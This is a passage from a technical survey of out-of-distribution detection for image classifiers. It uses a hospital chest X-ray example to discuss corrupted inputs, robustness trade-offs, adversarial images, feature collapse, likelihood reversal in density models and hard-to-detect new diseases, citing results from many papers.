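Other detectors do little better on average. *TASTE* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026) tested ten on CIFAR-10-C, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.63. The same ten scored 0.71 to 0.85 on datasets of unrelated images, such as house numbers and textures.

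The type of corruption matters as well as its severity. Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, trained networks that estimate how likely an image is under each class, and flagged images whose likelihood was unusually low or high. The table gives the AUROC for two of these networks on corrupted ImageNet photographs. The network in the middle column was trained to balance modelling the images against classifying them, while the other was trained only to classify them.

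| Corruption | Balanced training | Classification only |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.965 | 0.361 |
| Low contrast | 0.952 | 0.485 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.948 | 0.395 |
| Defocus blur | 0.878 | 0.428 |
| JPEG compression | 0.512 | 0.470 |
| Brightness | 0.441 | 0.443 |
| Snow | 0.309 | 0.409 |

Even the balanced network performed close to chance on JPEG compression, and it usually scored snowy pictures as less suspicious than clean ones. A detector can therefore have a good average over 15 types of corruption and still miss several of them entirely.

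### Changed inputs or wrong answers

People who disagree over whether altered images of known classes count as OOD also disagree about what a detector should flag. Some want it to flag everything that differs from the training data, even a blurred X-ray that the classifier labels correctly. Others want it to flag only inputs from outside the known classes. A third position is that it should flag whatever the classifier gets wrong, for any reason.

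In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) defend the third position for safety monitors, which are programs that block unsafe predictions while a system is running. One of their objections to OOD detection is that nobody can say where the training distribution ends. When they brightened CIFAR-10 photographs moderately, a network's accuracy fell by about 13% but stayed above 80%, and it is unclear whether such photographs should count as OOD. One can still tell which of the network's answers are wrong, at least when the test images have labels.

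They also argue that even a perfect OOD detector would be a poor safety monitor. Suppose the hospital receives 1,000 ordinary X-rays, of which the classifier gets 50 wrong, and 1,000 slightly blurred ones, of which it gets 200 wrong. A perfect OOD detector flags every blurred image and nothing else, so it catches 200 of the 250 errors (80%) but discards 800 correct answers. If the second 1,000 X-rays instead show diseases the classifier wasn't trained to recognize, it gets them all wrong. The detector then catches 1,000 of the 1,050 errors (95%) and discards no correct answers.

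Guérin and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. They tested two networks on three sets of familiar images, each combined with nine kinds of OOD input (three with new classes, three with corruptions and three with adversarial attacks), for a total of 54 tests. They simulated the perfect detector using the known labels. On new classes, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests. On corruptions and attacks, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

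Among six real detectors that Guérin and colleagues compared, the one that caught the most errors did not catch the most OOD inputs, so which detector looked best also depended on the goal. They also suggest defining "normal" for a monitor using only the training examples that the network classifies correctly. This raised the average share of errors that one monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

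Averly and Chao, in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, turn the same idea into a general framework. An input should be accepted if the classifier labels it correctly and rejected otherwise, so whether to reject an altered image depends on the classifier. Inputs from new classes should always be rejected. They tested five detection scores on several ImageNet classifiers, using four datasets of altered images of known objects and eight datasets of new classes.

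Their results suggest that a classifier should neither accept nor reject all altered images. On ImageNet-R, which shows known objects in other styles, a standard ResNet-50 was right 36.2% of the time, and a ResNet-50 from CLIP, a model that learned from images paired with text, was right 60.6%. Accepting every image would therefore let through many errors, but rejecting every image would discard CLIP's correct answers on more than half of them. The maximum softmax probability was generally the best score for separating right answers from wrong ones, on both ordinary and altered images. This makes sense, since training adjusts the softmax probabilities to predict the correct label. No single score was best on new classes.

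Existing detectors also do badly when they must accept every altered image of a known class. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) reports results for the energy score on ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet. The average AUROC was 0.875 when only ordinary images counted as familiar, and 0.590 when altered images of known classes did too. With altered images included, the AUROC on the hardest collection of new classes was 0.476, so the new classes looked, if anything, slightly less suspicious than the familiar images.

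Kozyra and Reinert instead look for changes that affect the classifier's output. Their measure combines how sensitive the output f is to each part of the input with how the data have shifted from a training density p to a new density q:

S = −E_q[∇f(x) · ∇log(q(x)/p(x))]

In the simplest example, each input is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct answer is x₂ − x₁. The training inputs form a round cloud centred at (0, 0), and the new inputs form an identical cloud centred 10 units away. For a model that has learned the rule exactly, ∇f is (−1, 1), and for two such clouds the second gradient is the displacement between them. If the new cloud is centred at (7.07, 7.07), S is 0, because adding the same amount to both numbers leaves the answer unchanged. If it is centred at (−7.07, 7.07), S is about −14.1. A detector that measured only distance from the training data would treat the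 two shifts alike.

The measure worked similarly on handwritten digits. Moving a digit sideways within a wide black border changed neither the network's accuracy nor the measure, while rotating it lowered accuracy and raised the measure. On CIFAR-10-C the method's AUROC was 0.62, slightly below the energy score's. But that test counts every corrupted image as one that should be flagged, so a method scores lower if it ignores harmless changes.

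Flagging only wrong answers has drawbacks too. Suppose a fault turns every X-ray black and the classifier always answers "no finding". Under Averly and Chao's rule, a detector should accept a healthy patient's image and reject an ill patient's, although the two images are identical. The classifier is right about the healthy patients only by luck. A technician would want to know about the fault in either case, and a slight fault may get worse.

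Corruption can also weaken the detector. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a collection of 3.1 million images for OOD research, includes a test with five levels of added noise. More noise generally made unfamiliar objects harder to detect, although a nearest-neighbour score improved on the most distant kinds at the two highest levels. A blurred X-ray that the classifier labels correctly may therefore still be worth retaking, because the blur could be hiding a disease the classifier wasn't trained to recognise.

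How well a score detects errors is also hard to measure reliably. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* compared pairs of scores for spotting wrong answers on corrupted images. In one case, one score beat the other on each of the 15 corruption types separately, but on a second set of images its AUROC was at least 0.05 lower for a particular mixture of types. This can happen because AUROC on a mixture also depends on how errors under one corruption compare with correct answers under another.

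### How robustness removes the signal

The commonest way to make a classifier robust is augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training images with their labels unchanged. If the engineers add a blurred copy g(x) of every X-ray x, training favours features that are the same for both. In the extreme case,

features of g(x) = features of x

The logits are then the same, as is every detection score computed from the features or the logits, so the AUROC between sharp and blurred X-rays is exactly 0.5. *Control+Shift* (2024) found that augmentation improved robustness in its experiments and offers a related explanation, that augmentation may reduce the shift the model effectively encounters.

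The networks of Mackowiak and colleagues show a similar trade-off. Moving from balanced training to training for classification alone raised accuracy on clean images from 71.7% to 76.3% and lowered the error on corrupted ones, but it reduced the AUROC for detecting Gaussian noise from 0.948 to 0.395.

Averly and Chao tested the softmax score on ImageNet-R, with thresholds set to accept 95% of ordinary images. It accepted 71.6% of the restyled images with the standard ResNet-50 and 92.3% with CLIP's ResNet-50. Acceptance was about 21 percentage points higher with CLIP and accuracy was 24 points higher, so many of the extra images accepted may have been classified correctly. But the detector rejected only 7.7% of the restyled images, while CLIP misclassified 39.4%, so at least 31.7% were both misclassified and accepted.

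Averly and Chao argue that robustness and error detection improve together, because more accurate classifiers achieved higher F1 scores when separating their correct answers on altered images from their wrong ones. Part of that trend comes from F1 itself, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that are accepted. A detector that accepts every answer separates nothing, but its F1 is 2a / (1 + a), where a is the classifier's accuracy. Its score therefore rises from 0.53 at an accuracy of 36.2% to 0.75 at 60.6%.

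One way around the conflict is to train the network to identify the corruption as well as the class. *Label Augmentation for Neural Networks Robustness* (2024) labels each altered image with both its class and the kind of alteration, so the network learns to recognise a dog in a noisy picture and also that the picture is noisy. This only covers the kinds of alteration included in training. A separate detector could also check the pixels for corruption, since blur is still present in the image even if the classifier has been trained to ignore it.

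### Deliberate corruption

An adversarial example is a corrupted input that someone made on purpose. It still belongs to a known class and usually looks normal to a person, but small changes to the pixels move its features towards a wrong class. Intent is not visible in the image, and Guérin and colleagues ask whether random pixel changes that cause a few extra mistakes should count as an attack.

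Very small changes to an image can alter a classifier's output if they are chosen for their effect on the network. If a logit depended linearly on n pixel values, a change in the most effective direction would move it about √n times as far as a typical random change of the same size. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the factor is about 388. Real networks are not linear, but the comparison shows why a change too faint to notice can affect the output more than visible noise does.

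Detectors tuned to accidental corruption can therefore miss deliberate attacks. In the X-ray with an average squared difference of 8 between neighbouring pixels, unrelated changes of one grey level per pixel would raise the average only to 10, well within the variation that clean X-rays might show. Low confidence is also an unreliable warning sign, because the changes can make the classifier very confident in the wrong class. In Kozyra and Reinert's tests, the AUROC of the softmax score on attacked images was 0.36 for CIFAR-10 and 0.25 for ImageNet, so attacked images usually looked less suspicious than ordinary ones. Reversing the score would help with attacked images, but its AUROC on collections of unrelated images, tested against ImageNet, would fall from 0.87 to 0.13.

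Detectors that did well on unrelated images did not necessarily do well on attacks, or vice versa. On ImageNet, the detector ViM, which combines features and logits, scored 0.94 on unrelated images but 0.38 on attacks. Another, SCOPED, which relies on an image-generating model, scored 0.79 on attacks but 0.48 on unrelated images.

Unlike accidental blur, an attacker who knows how the detector works can look for an input that misleads the classifier and still gets an ordinary detection score. Mackowiak and colleagues tested their networks against attacks on the classifier alone and attacks on both the classifier and the detector. Misleading the classifier alone took changes to the input about twice as large as for an ordinary ResNet-50, and misleading both took even larger changes. Detection still worked reasonably well in some of these tests but not all. Testing a detector only against attacks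 that ignore it is therefore likely to overstate how well it protects against an attacker who knows about it.

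## Why do classifiers sometimes accept inputs that have nothing to do with their task?

A photograph of a cat is often easier to detect than a slightly blurred chest X-ray, because it differs from a normal chest X-ray in colour, texture and subject. Cao and colleagues got good results on unrelated images. But classifiers can still accept such images, as the chest X-ray classifier did when it labelled a knee as lung disease. A detector that works from a classifier's features or logits can use only the information that the classifier has kept, and the classifier can do its task without keeping the information that distinguishes a cat from an X-ray.

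### What a classifier leaves out

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, illustrate this with inputs made of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. In the training data, both come from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label depends only on whether x₁ is positive or negative, apart from occasional random errors, so the best classifier uses x₁ and ignores x₂. The input (1, 1000) lies about a thousand standard deviations from the training data. A classifier that uses only x₁ nevertheless gives it the same features, the same logits and the same detection score as the ordinary input (1, 0).

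Whether this is a failure depends on what x₂ measures, which can't be determined from the training data. If x₂ is a medical value, a doctor would want to know that it is wildly abnormal, but if it is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it.

van Amersfoort and colleagues use the term "feature collapse" for different inputs ending up with the same features. To prevent it, they add a penalty during training:

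λ (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)²

K_c measures how close the input's features are to the centre of class c, and the gradient ∇ₓ measures how fast the sum of these values changes with the input. The penalty grows when the sum changes too quickly or hardly at all. When trained on two crescent-shaped classes of points, a network with this penalty was confident only near the training data. Penalising only fast changes gave much worse results. However, van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty doesn't guarantee sensitivity in every direction. In their example, a classifier could satisfy it by responding to x₁ at the right rate while ignoring x₂. Forcing a network to respond to irrelevant changes can also make classification harder.

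Networks trained on photographs also ignore some features of their inputs. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. It labelled the dogs as trucks, with nearly the same high confidence as it had for real trucks. They also tested an ImageNet classifier on pictures of striped patterns, which belong to none of its classes. Scores based on the logits did about as well as chance at telling these pictures from ImageNet images.

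### Training on a single kind of image

The hospital's classifier may be especially prone to this problem because all its training images are chest X-rays. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, call such training data single-domain, meaning that the images share a sensor, a style or a narrow subject. The features that mark an image as part of the domain don't help to identify its class. Every X-ray is grey and shows ribs, for example, whether or not the patient has pneumonia. In CIFAR-10, by contrast, the classes come from varied settings, so the setting can help to separate a ship from a horse.

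A linear model shows why training discards the shared features. Write each training image as x = y·a + s, where y is +1 or −1 depending on the class, a is the direction that separates the classes, and s is variation unrelated to the class. The network computes features z = Ax, and training penalizes large entries in A, as is common. Responding to directions at right angles to a increases the penalty without improving the classification, so the best A maps them to zero. If an unrelated input differs from an ordinary one by a shift δ at right angles to a, then Aδ = 0, and the two inputs have the same features, however large δ is.

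In a deep network the loss is usually partial. The differences between the means of C classes span at most C − 1 directions. For the hospital's three classes, that is a plane in a space of several hundred dimensions. Training tends to squeeze the features towards those few directions, and Yang and colleagues call the resulting loss of sensitivity to domain changes "domain-sensitivity collapse".

Their theorem has two conditions. Ordinary and unrelated inputs must both have little left outside the class directions, with an average squared length of at most τ². Within the class directions, the two must also look alike, up to a small difference ε. The scores of a nearest-neighbour detector then satisfy

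difference between the two sets of scores ≤ ε + 4τ²

The left side is the average amount the scores would have to move to turn one set into the other. (One step of the proof gives a term proportional to τ instead of τ², but both versions shrink to zero as τ does.) A similar bound holds for the top softmax probability and the energy score, because the classifier's last layer hardly responds to anything outside the class directions.

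A small difference in scores can still be useful. If every ordinary X-ray scores below 0.01 and every cat scores 0.03, a detector can separate them perfectly. The theorem therefore shows how a detector can lose the signal, but not that it must. Yang and colleagues present their bounds as this kind of diagnosis, not as sharp limits.

Yang and colleagues tested the idea on eight single-domain datasets, holding back about a third of the classes in each and repeating every test with five different choices of held-back classes. The unrelated images were handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes, three collections of small photographs, and chest X-rays. As in the plankton study, they set the threshold to catch 95% of the outliers, so the figures below are false-alarm rates on ordinary images, for which random guessing would give 95%.

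They measured the squeezing with the effective rank, which counts how many directions the features effectively spread over. It is exp(−Σ q_i log q_i), where q_i is the share of the variance in direction i. The effective rank is 2 when two directions have equal shares, and about 1.06 when the shares are 99% and 1%. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features, trained in the ordinary way.

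| Training images | Classes | Effective rank | Variance within classes | False alarms, softmax | False alarms, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 1% | 53% | 13% |
| Clothing | 7 | 6.2 | 3% | 20% | 6% |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 2% | 64% | 52% |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 7% | 77% | 4% |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 | 65% | 35% | 30% |
| Satellite images | 7 | 8.1 | 7% | 50% | 14% |
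| Waste | 6 | 79.0 | 77% | 35% | 14% |
| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 90% | 71% | 47% |

In six of the eight datasets, the effective rank is close to the number of classes, which confirms the squeezing. But its severity does not predict how badly the detectors perform. The rock classifier had by far the most varied features but some of the worst detection results, perhaps because it had only 1,245 training images and classified about two thirds of its test images correctly. The kidney classifier's features were severely squeezed, yet the Mahalanobis score had a false-alarm rate of only 4%.

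The Mahalanobis score can do this because it gives extra weight to directions where ordinary images hardly vary. Yang and colleagues argue that this weight is limited because practical versions of the score add a small constant to the scatter. Their measurements suggest that some signal usually survives. In 38 of 40 tests, unrelated images had more left outside the class directions than ordinary images did.

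An unrelated image can be harder to catch than a new class from the same domain. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) reports the colon classifier's results separately for each collection of outliers. With the softmax score, catching 95% of the held-back tissue types meant wrongly flagging 59.1% of ordinary images. The figure was 96.1% for textures, 63.5% for house numbers and only 3.3% for chest X-rays. How different two images look to a person is a poor guide to how differently a classifier treats them. Chest X-rays were by far the easiest of these three to detect, although they might seem the closest to colon tissue because both are medical images.

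### What a general-purpose model notices and misses

DINOv2 is a general-purpose image model trained on varied images without class labels. Yang and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis score to its features without further training. When set to catch 95% of unrelated images, this method wrongly flagged only 1.09% of ordinary ones, but when set to catch 95% of images from new classes in the same domain, it wrongly flagged 81.21%, which is not far from guessing. For new types of colon tissue, the false alarm rate was 100% and the AUROC was 0.29, meaning that the score usually rated the new types as less unusual than the familiar ones.

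Ordinary classifiers have a milder version of the opposite problem, since they carry more information about the classes and less about the domain. Further training can turn one kind of model into the other. When Yang and colleagues trained DINOv2 to classify the images of each dataset, its average false-alarm rate on new classes fell from 81.21% to 68.30%, but its rate on unrelated images rose from 1.09% to 22.30%. At least part of the loss of sensitivity to unrelated images therefore comes from the training, not from a poor starting point.

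One remedy is to run both models, as Yang and colleagues do in the 2025 paper. They place a filter in front of the classifier's own detector. The filter computes a nearest-neighbour score from DINOv2 features and rejects any image that scores higher than 99% of training images. The classifier's detector then checks the remaining images. With a nearest-neighbour detector in the second stage, the filter reduced false alarms on unrelated images from 25.8% to 2.5%, averaged over ten datasets. On new classes, the rate fell only from 64.4% to 64.3%.

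The filter helped the rock classifier much less, and the average does not include that classifier. A few odd training images, including one of a marble countertop, pushed the threshold so high that the false-alarm rate fell only from 61.8% to 52.5%. Lowering the share of training images that had to pass from 99% to 98% cut the rate to 27.9%. However, a stricter threshold also rejects more ordinary images. Using the filter would also require the hospital to run a second large network on every input.

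Teacher-guided training, the remedy in the 2026 paper, avoids that second network by passing some of what DINOv2 encodes to the classifier during training:

1. DINOv2, the "teacher", computes features for every training image.
2. The method works out the directions that separate the teacher's class means and removes them from those features. If an image lies at (3, 4) from the overall mean and the classes differ only along the first axis, what remains is (0, 4). The remainder describes style, recording conditions and other variation within a class.
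3. A small extra network learns to predict this remainder from the classifier's own features, while the classifier learns its usual task. The combined loss is the usual classification loss plus 1 − cos(prediction, remainder), so the classifier has to keep enough information to make the prediction.
4. After training, the engineers discard the teacher and the extra network. They can then use any ordinary detector on the classifier's features, at no added cost per image.

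No stage requires outliers. The effective rank rose on seven of the eight datasets, for example from 5.2 to 12.1 on colon tissue. The table gives the average false-alarm rates for a ResNet-50 before and after the change.

| Detector | Unrelated images, before | After | New classes, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 34.98% | 22.71% | 70.28% | 68.39% |
| Mahalanobis | 25.55% | 13.94% | 70.12% | 59.07% |
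| Energy | 52.69% | 41.73% | 73.92% | 67.48% |

The gain for the Mahalanobis score may be smaller than this. Averaging Yang and colleagues' per-dataset results gives a fall from 22.5% to 15.6% on unrelated images and from 68.4% to 63.2% on new classes.

Either way, the trained classifier remains far from the teacher's 1.09% on unrelated images. Some combinations got worse. On clothing, for example, false alarms with the energy score rose from 15.8% to 53.7%. Classification accuracy rose by 7.7 percentage points on rocks but fell by 4.1 on yoga poses. The method also helped much less when the classifier itself started from DINOv2, probably because the teacher then added little. Yang and colleagues regard detecting new classes within a single domain as largely unsolved. For a hospital concerned mainly with images of cats and knees, the separate filter looks like the better choice if the hospital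 has enough computing power.

### When unrelated images look more probable than familiar ones

Another approach is to model the images instead of relying on a classifier. A density model estimates p(x), roughly how probable an image x is under the distribution that produced the training data. A hospital could train one on its chest X-rays and reject any image with a low density. The model has to account for the whole image, so there is no obvious reason it would ignore the features that distinguish a cat from an X-ray.

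*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reported an unexpected problem with this idea. The researchers trained Glow, a network that computes an exact density for each image, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, then compared its densities for new CIFAR-10 photographs and for house numbers from SVHN. They measured density in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density. The photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the gap is about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number had about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical photograph.

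The reversal also occurred with other models and datasets. A model trained on pictures of clothing rated handwritten digits as more probable than clothing, and two other common types of density model behaved the same way. Averaging five models did not help. The reversal occurred in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 photographs as more probable than house numbers.

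### Explanations for the reversal

Simple pixel statistics explain part of this. Suppose a density model is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, which fits its training data exactly. The average log density for any data with mean 0 and variance v is then −0.92 − v/2, which is −1.42 for the training data and −1.04 for data with a variance of 0.25. The narrower data come from the wrong distribution but get a higher density because they stay close to the centre.

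Nalisnick and colleagues used an approximation to show that much the same happens with images. Images of house numbers have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less, so they fall within the photographs' spread. Moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised the density of both collections, and images of a single uniform colour got the highest density of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension. A density model of chest X-rays might likewise rate a blank grey rectangle as more probable than any real X-ray.

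A related explanation is that simple images take fewer bits to describe than complex ones, whatever they show. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) notes that the reversal is strongest when the training images are more complex than the outliers.

A model may also assign high density to an image it would never produce. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) explains this with a bell curve in many dimensions. If each of 3,072 pixel values follows an independent bell curve with standard deviation 1, the density is highest at the centre, where every value is average. But there is so little space near the centre that practically no samples fall there. Almost all of them lie about √3072 ≈ 55 away from it, in a thin shell that forms the distribution's typical set. The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 is consistent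 with this explanation, because it never generated anything like a house number.

### Repairs

If unrelated images can have too high a density as well as too low a one, a detector should check for both. The test that Nalisnick and colleagues propose takes M images and flags them if

| average of −log p(x) over the M images − average over the training images | > ε

The threshold ε comes from ordinary images held back from training. The house numbers, at 2.389 bits per dimension, are far from the CIFAR-10 training average of 3.386, so a group of them fails the test even though each is highly probable under the model. The test worked in several of the hard cases from 2018. It can still miss unrelated images whose average density matches that of the training data, and its results on the same pair of datasets varied greatly with the type of density model.

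Likelihood ratios, which Ren and colleagues proposed in 2019, use a second model to cancel out the simple pixel statistics. They train this background model on altered copies of the training images, so that it learns the general statistics but less of the content, and then score each image by

log p(x) − log p_background(x)

Suppose an X-ray gets a log density of −100 from the main model and −130 from the background model, while a blank image gets −40 and −42. The blank image has the higher density under the main model, but the X-ray has the higher log ratio between the two models, at 30 compared with 2. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) lists an AUROC of 0.930 for this method at telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. The result depends on a background model that captures the right statistics, and the best way to alter the images may differ between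 photographs and X-rays.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several other repairs and criticises them all for reducing the model's output to one or a few numbers and so wasting information inside the model. One corrects the density for the complexity of the image. Another, WAIC, combines the densities from several models and lowers the score when they disagree. A third, likelihood regret, measures how much the density of an image would rise if the model were adjusted to fit that image alone.

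The reversal may be less of a concern outside images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) reports that it is rare in tables of data. For images, researchers were still proposing fixes in 2026, including one in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*.

### Why a better density model can be a worse detector

Li and colleagues argue that even a well-fitted density model is not enough to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Whether an input is more likely to come from outside the training distribution depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), and a density model estimates only the denominator.

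Their simplest example uses single numbers. Ordinary inputs come from N(0, 1), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs come from N(2, 1). The density model is a bell curve N(μ, 1), and an input is more suspicious the further it lies from μ. Setting μ = 0 describes the ordinary inputs perfectly and gives an AUROC of about 0.855. This model wrongly treats −2 as just as suspicious as 2, although OOD inputs are likely to lie to the right of 0. Moving μ far to the left makes the model describe the data very poorly, but it also makes larger numbers always look more suspicious, which raises the AUROC to about 0.921, the best possible.

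The bad model detects the outliers better only because they happen to lie on the right. If they came from N(−2, 1) instead, the correct model's AUROC would still be 0.855, while the AUROC of a model with μ = −3 would fall from 0.921 to about 0.08. The example shows that a better fit doesn't guarantee better detection, but it is no reason to prefer a bad fit when nobody knows what the outliers will look like.

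Li and colleagues found the same conflict in larger models. They described the features of an ImageNet classifier with one bell-shaped cloud per class, as the Mahalanobis score does, and then deliberately made the shape of the clouds less accurate. The fit to ordinary images got worse, while detection of new classes steadily improved. They also trained density models of various sizes on photographs of faces and tested them on CIFAR-10. The models with the worst fit detected poorly, but beyond a certain point, models with a better fit had a lower AUROC. The Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator trained on ImageNet, was very poor at detecting textures, though it did reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals. It could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately without having trained on them, so its reconstruction error was of little use for detecting them.

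*OOD Detection with immature Models* supports this, reporting that partly trained density models mostly detect outliers better than fully trained ones. But stopping training early does not reliably fix the problem, because in the 2018 experiments images of house numbers had the higher density throughout training.

Density also depends on how the data are recorded. Suppose the brightness b of an image is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so every brightness has the same density. If engineers record b² instead, the density at b = 0.1 becomes nine times that at b = 0.9, although the images are the same. The ratio that a detector needs doesn't change, because recording b² multiplies its numerator and denominator by the same factor.

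Typical sets have the same problem, according to Li and colleagues, because whether an input looks typical depends on which measurement someone chooses. In the bell curve with 3,072 dimensions, the centre looks highly unusual if one measures distance from zero, since almost all samples lie about 55 away. But it looks typical if one measures the average of the 3,072 values, which is close to zero for almost every sample.

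The choice of what to model depends on what the detector should catch. Li and colleagues imagine a training set of images covering 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If half the images show dogs and the breeds within each species are equally common, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed. A model that learns the frequency of every breed will therefore tend to rate dogs as more suspicious than cats. If the detector is meant to catch other animals, it would be better to model only whether an image shows a dog or a cat.

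One way to leave out such detail is to estimate density from the features of a pretrained network instead of from pixels. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, did this with a diffusion model and matched leading detectors. They conclude that the problem lies in the properties of pixel data, not in likelihood itself. But a density model built on features can use only the information those features contain. Features from a network trained only on chest X-rays may have lost the information that distinguishes a cat. DINOv2's features would probably contain that information but could lack what is needed to detect the collapsed lung.

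## Why are new kinds of familiar-looking input the hardest to detect?

If a classifier was trained on chest X-rays but none of collapsed lungs, a clean X-ray of one differs from the training images only in the disease. Detectors usually catch such inputs less often than photographs of cats or badly prepared scans, and in one large test on chest X-rays they did no better than guessing.

### The evidence from medical images

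Cao and colleagues ran four evaluations, each with a classifier for a different type of medical image. The table lists what the detectors had to catch.

| Classifier's images | Unrelated | Incorrectly prepared | Novel related |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal chest X-rays | photographs, letters and digits, noise, bone X-rays | side views, children's X-rays, frontal views taken from the other direction | enlarged heart, nodule, mass, collapsed lung |
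| Side-view chest X-rays | the same | frontal views, children's X-rays | the same four |
| Photographs of the retina | photographs, letters and digits, noise | poor-quality retinal photographs | images from a glaucoma collection |
| Lymph node tissue | photographs, letters and digits, noise, blood smears | other tissues and stains | none available |

The simplest detector measured how far a new image lay from its nearest neighbours among 1,000 training images, without using the classifier. Others used the classifier's top probability, its logits or its features. One of these was a small binary classifier trained to separate the features of ordinary inputs from those of outliers. The rest used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. The idea was that autoencoders would rebuild unfamiliar images badly.

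All these detectors needed some outliers for tuning. Cao and colleagues assumed that a developer would have a few kinds of outlier, but not the kinds that appear later. For unrelated inputs, they tuned on three randomly chosen collections and tested on the others. For unseen chest diseases, they tuned on one disease, such as nodules, and tested on the other three, repeating this for each disease. The test sets held equal numbers of ordinary and OOD images, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

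Many methods detected unrelated and badly prepared images adequately in every evaluation except the one on lymph node tissue. In both chest evaluations, no method detected unseen diseases with accuracy significantly above chance. That includes the binary classifier, which had the best average over all the tests and which Cao and colleagues recommend as the default.

Accuracy can understate how well a detector separates new diseases from ordinary X-rays. A detector may rank collapsed lungs above most ordinary X-rays and still be only about 50% accurate if a threshold that worked for nodules is wrong for collapsed lungs. But the threshold is probably not the only problem. When Cao and colleagues plotted an autoencoder's features, the unseen diseases were mixed in with the ordinary X-rays, while the other two kinds of input were separate.

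Newer detectors do better, but new kinds of familiar-looking input are still the hardest to detect. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. Their detector adds noise to an image in five steps and checks whether the network's noise estimates change as they do for ordinary images. They compared classes held back from the same collection with images from the other collections.

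| Familiar images | AUROC, held-back classes | AUROC, other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 0.896 | 0.956 |
| Skin lesions | 0.773 | 0.991 |
| Colon tissue | 0.921 | 0.966 |
| Kidney cells | 0.646 | 0.999 |
| Chest X-rays (pneumonia) | 0.868 | 1.000 |
| Chest X-rays (Covid-19) | 0.893 | 0.707 |

The score of 0.868 for pneumonia is far better than the results of Cao and colleagues, but it came from an easier task. The familiar images in that task all showed healthy chests, so any sign of disease was new. In Cao and colleagues' test, the familiar images already showed ten kinds of finding, and the detector had to pick out an eleventh.

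Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 methods. The best, a Mahalanobis score that combines distances from many layers of the network, reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on near-OOD images. Its results on tumour cells suggest that much of this performance came from detecting differences in scanner and institution. It separated the familiar cells almost perfectly from those of another species, whose images came from another scanner and institution. It did much worse on a different type of human tumour from the same scanner and institution, where little but the cells had changed. The method's weights also came from examples of outliers, which a hospital might not have.

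Recognising a new disease is hard even for systems that are given its name. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which teams had to identify six findings, such as goitre and scoliosis, without any training labels for them. The winning team's average AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.93 on thirty findings it had labels for. The next two teams scored 0.67 and 0.59. The other four listed scored close to 0.5, but they did so on the labelled findings too, so their results are little evidence of how hard new findings are to recognise. A detector has a different task, since it must flag a goitre without having been given goitre as a possible finding.

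Results like these could have three causes. The new inputs may really overlap with the familiar ones, the classifier may have discarded the information that distinguishes them, or the detector may lack information about which differences matter. Each cause needs a different remedy, and AUROC alone is not enough to identify which one is responsible.

### Overlap

Suppose a detector's scores for ordinary X-rays follow N(0, 1) and its scores for a new disease follow N(d, 1), so the two groups lie further apart the larger d is. Then

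AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. No other rule that uses this score can do better, because a higher score always makes the new disease relatively more likely.

| d | AUROC | Caught at 5% false alarms | False alarms needed to catch 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 13% | 87% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 64% | 36% |
| 5 | above 0.999 | nearly all | 0.04% |

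A photograph of a cat might have a d of 5 on many measures, while a small collapsed lung might have a d of 0.5. Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.92 misses more than a third of the new cases at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Two kinds of images can overlap on each score and still be separable when the scores are combined. If sixteen independent measurements each have a d of 0.5, their sum has a d of 0.5 × √16 = 2. A detector that uses more of the image can therefore separate the two kinds better, provided it adds up the right measurements.

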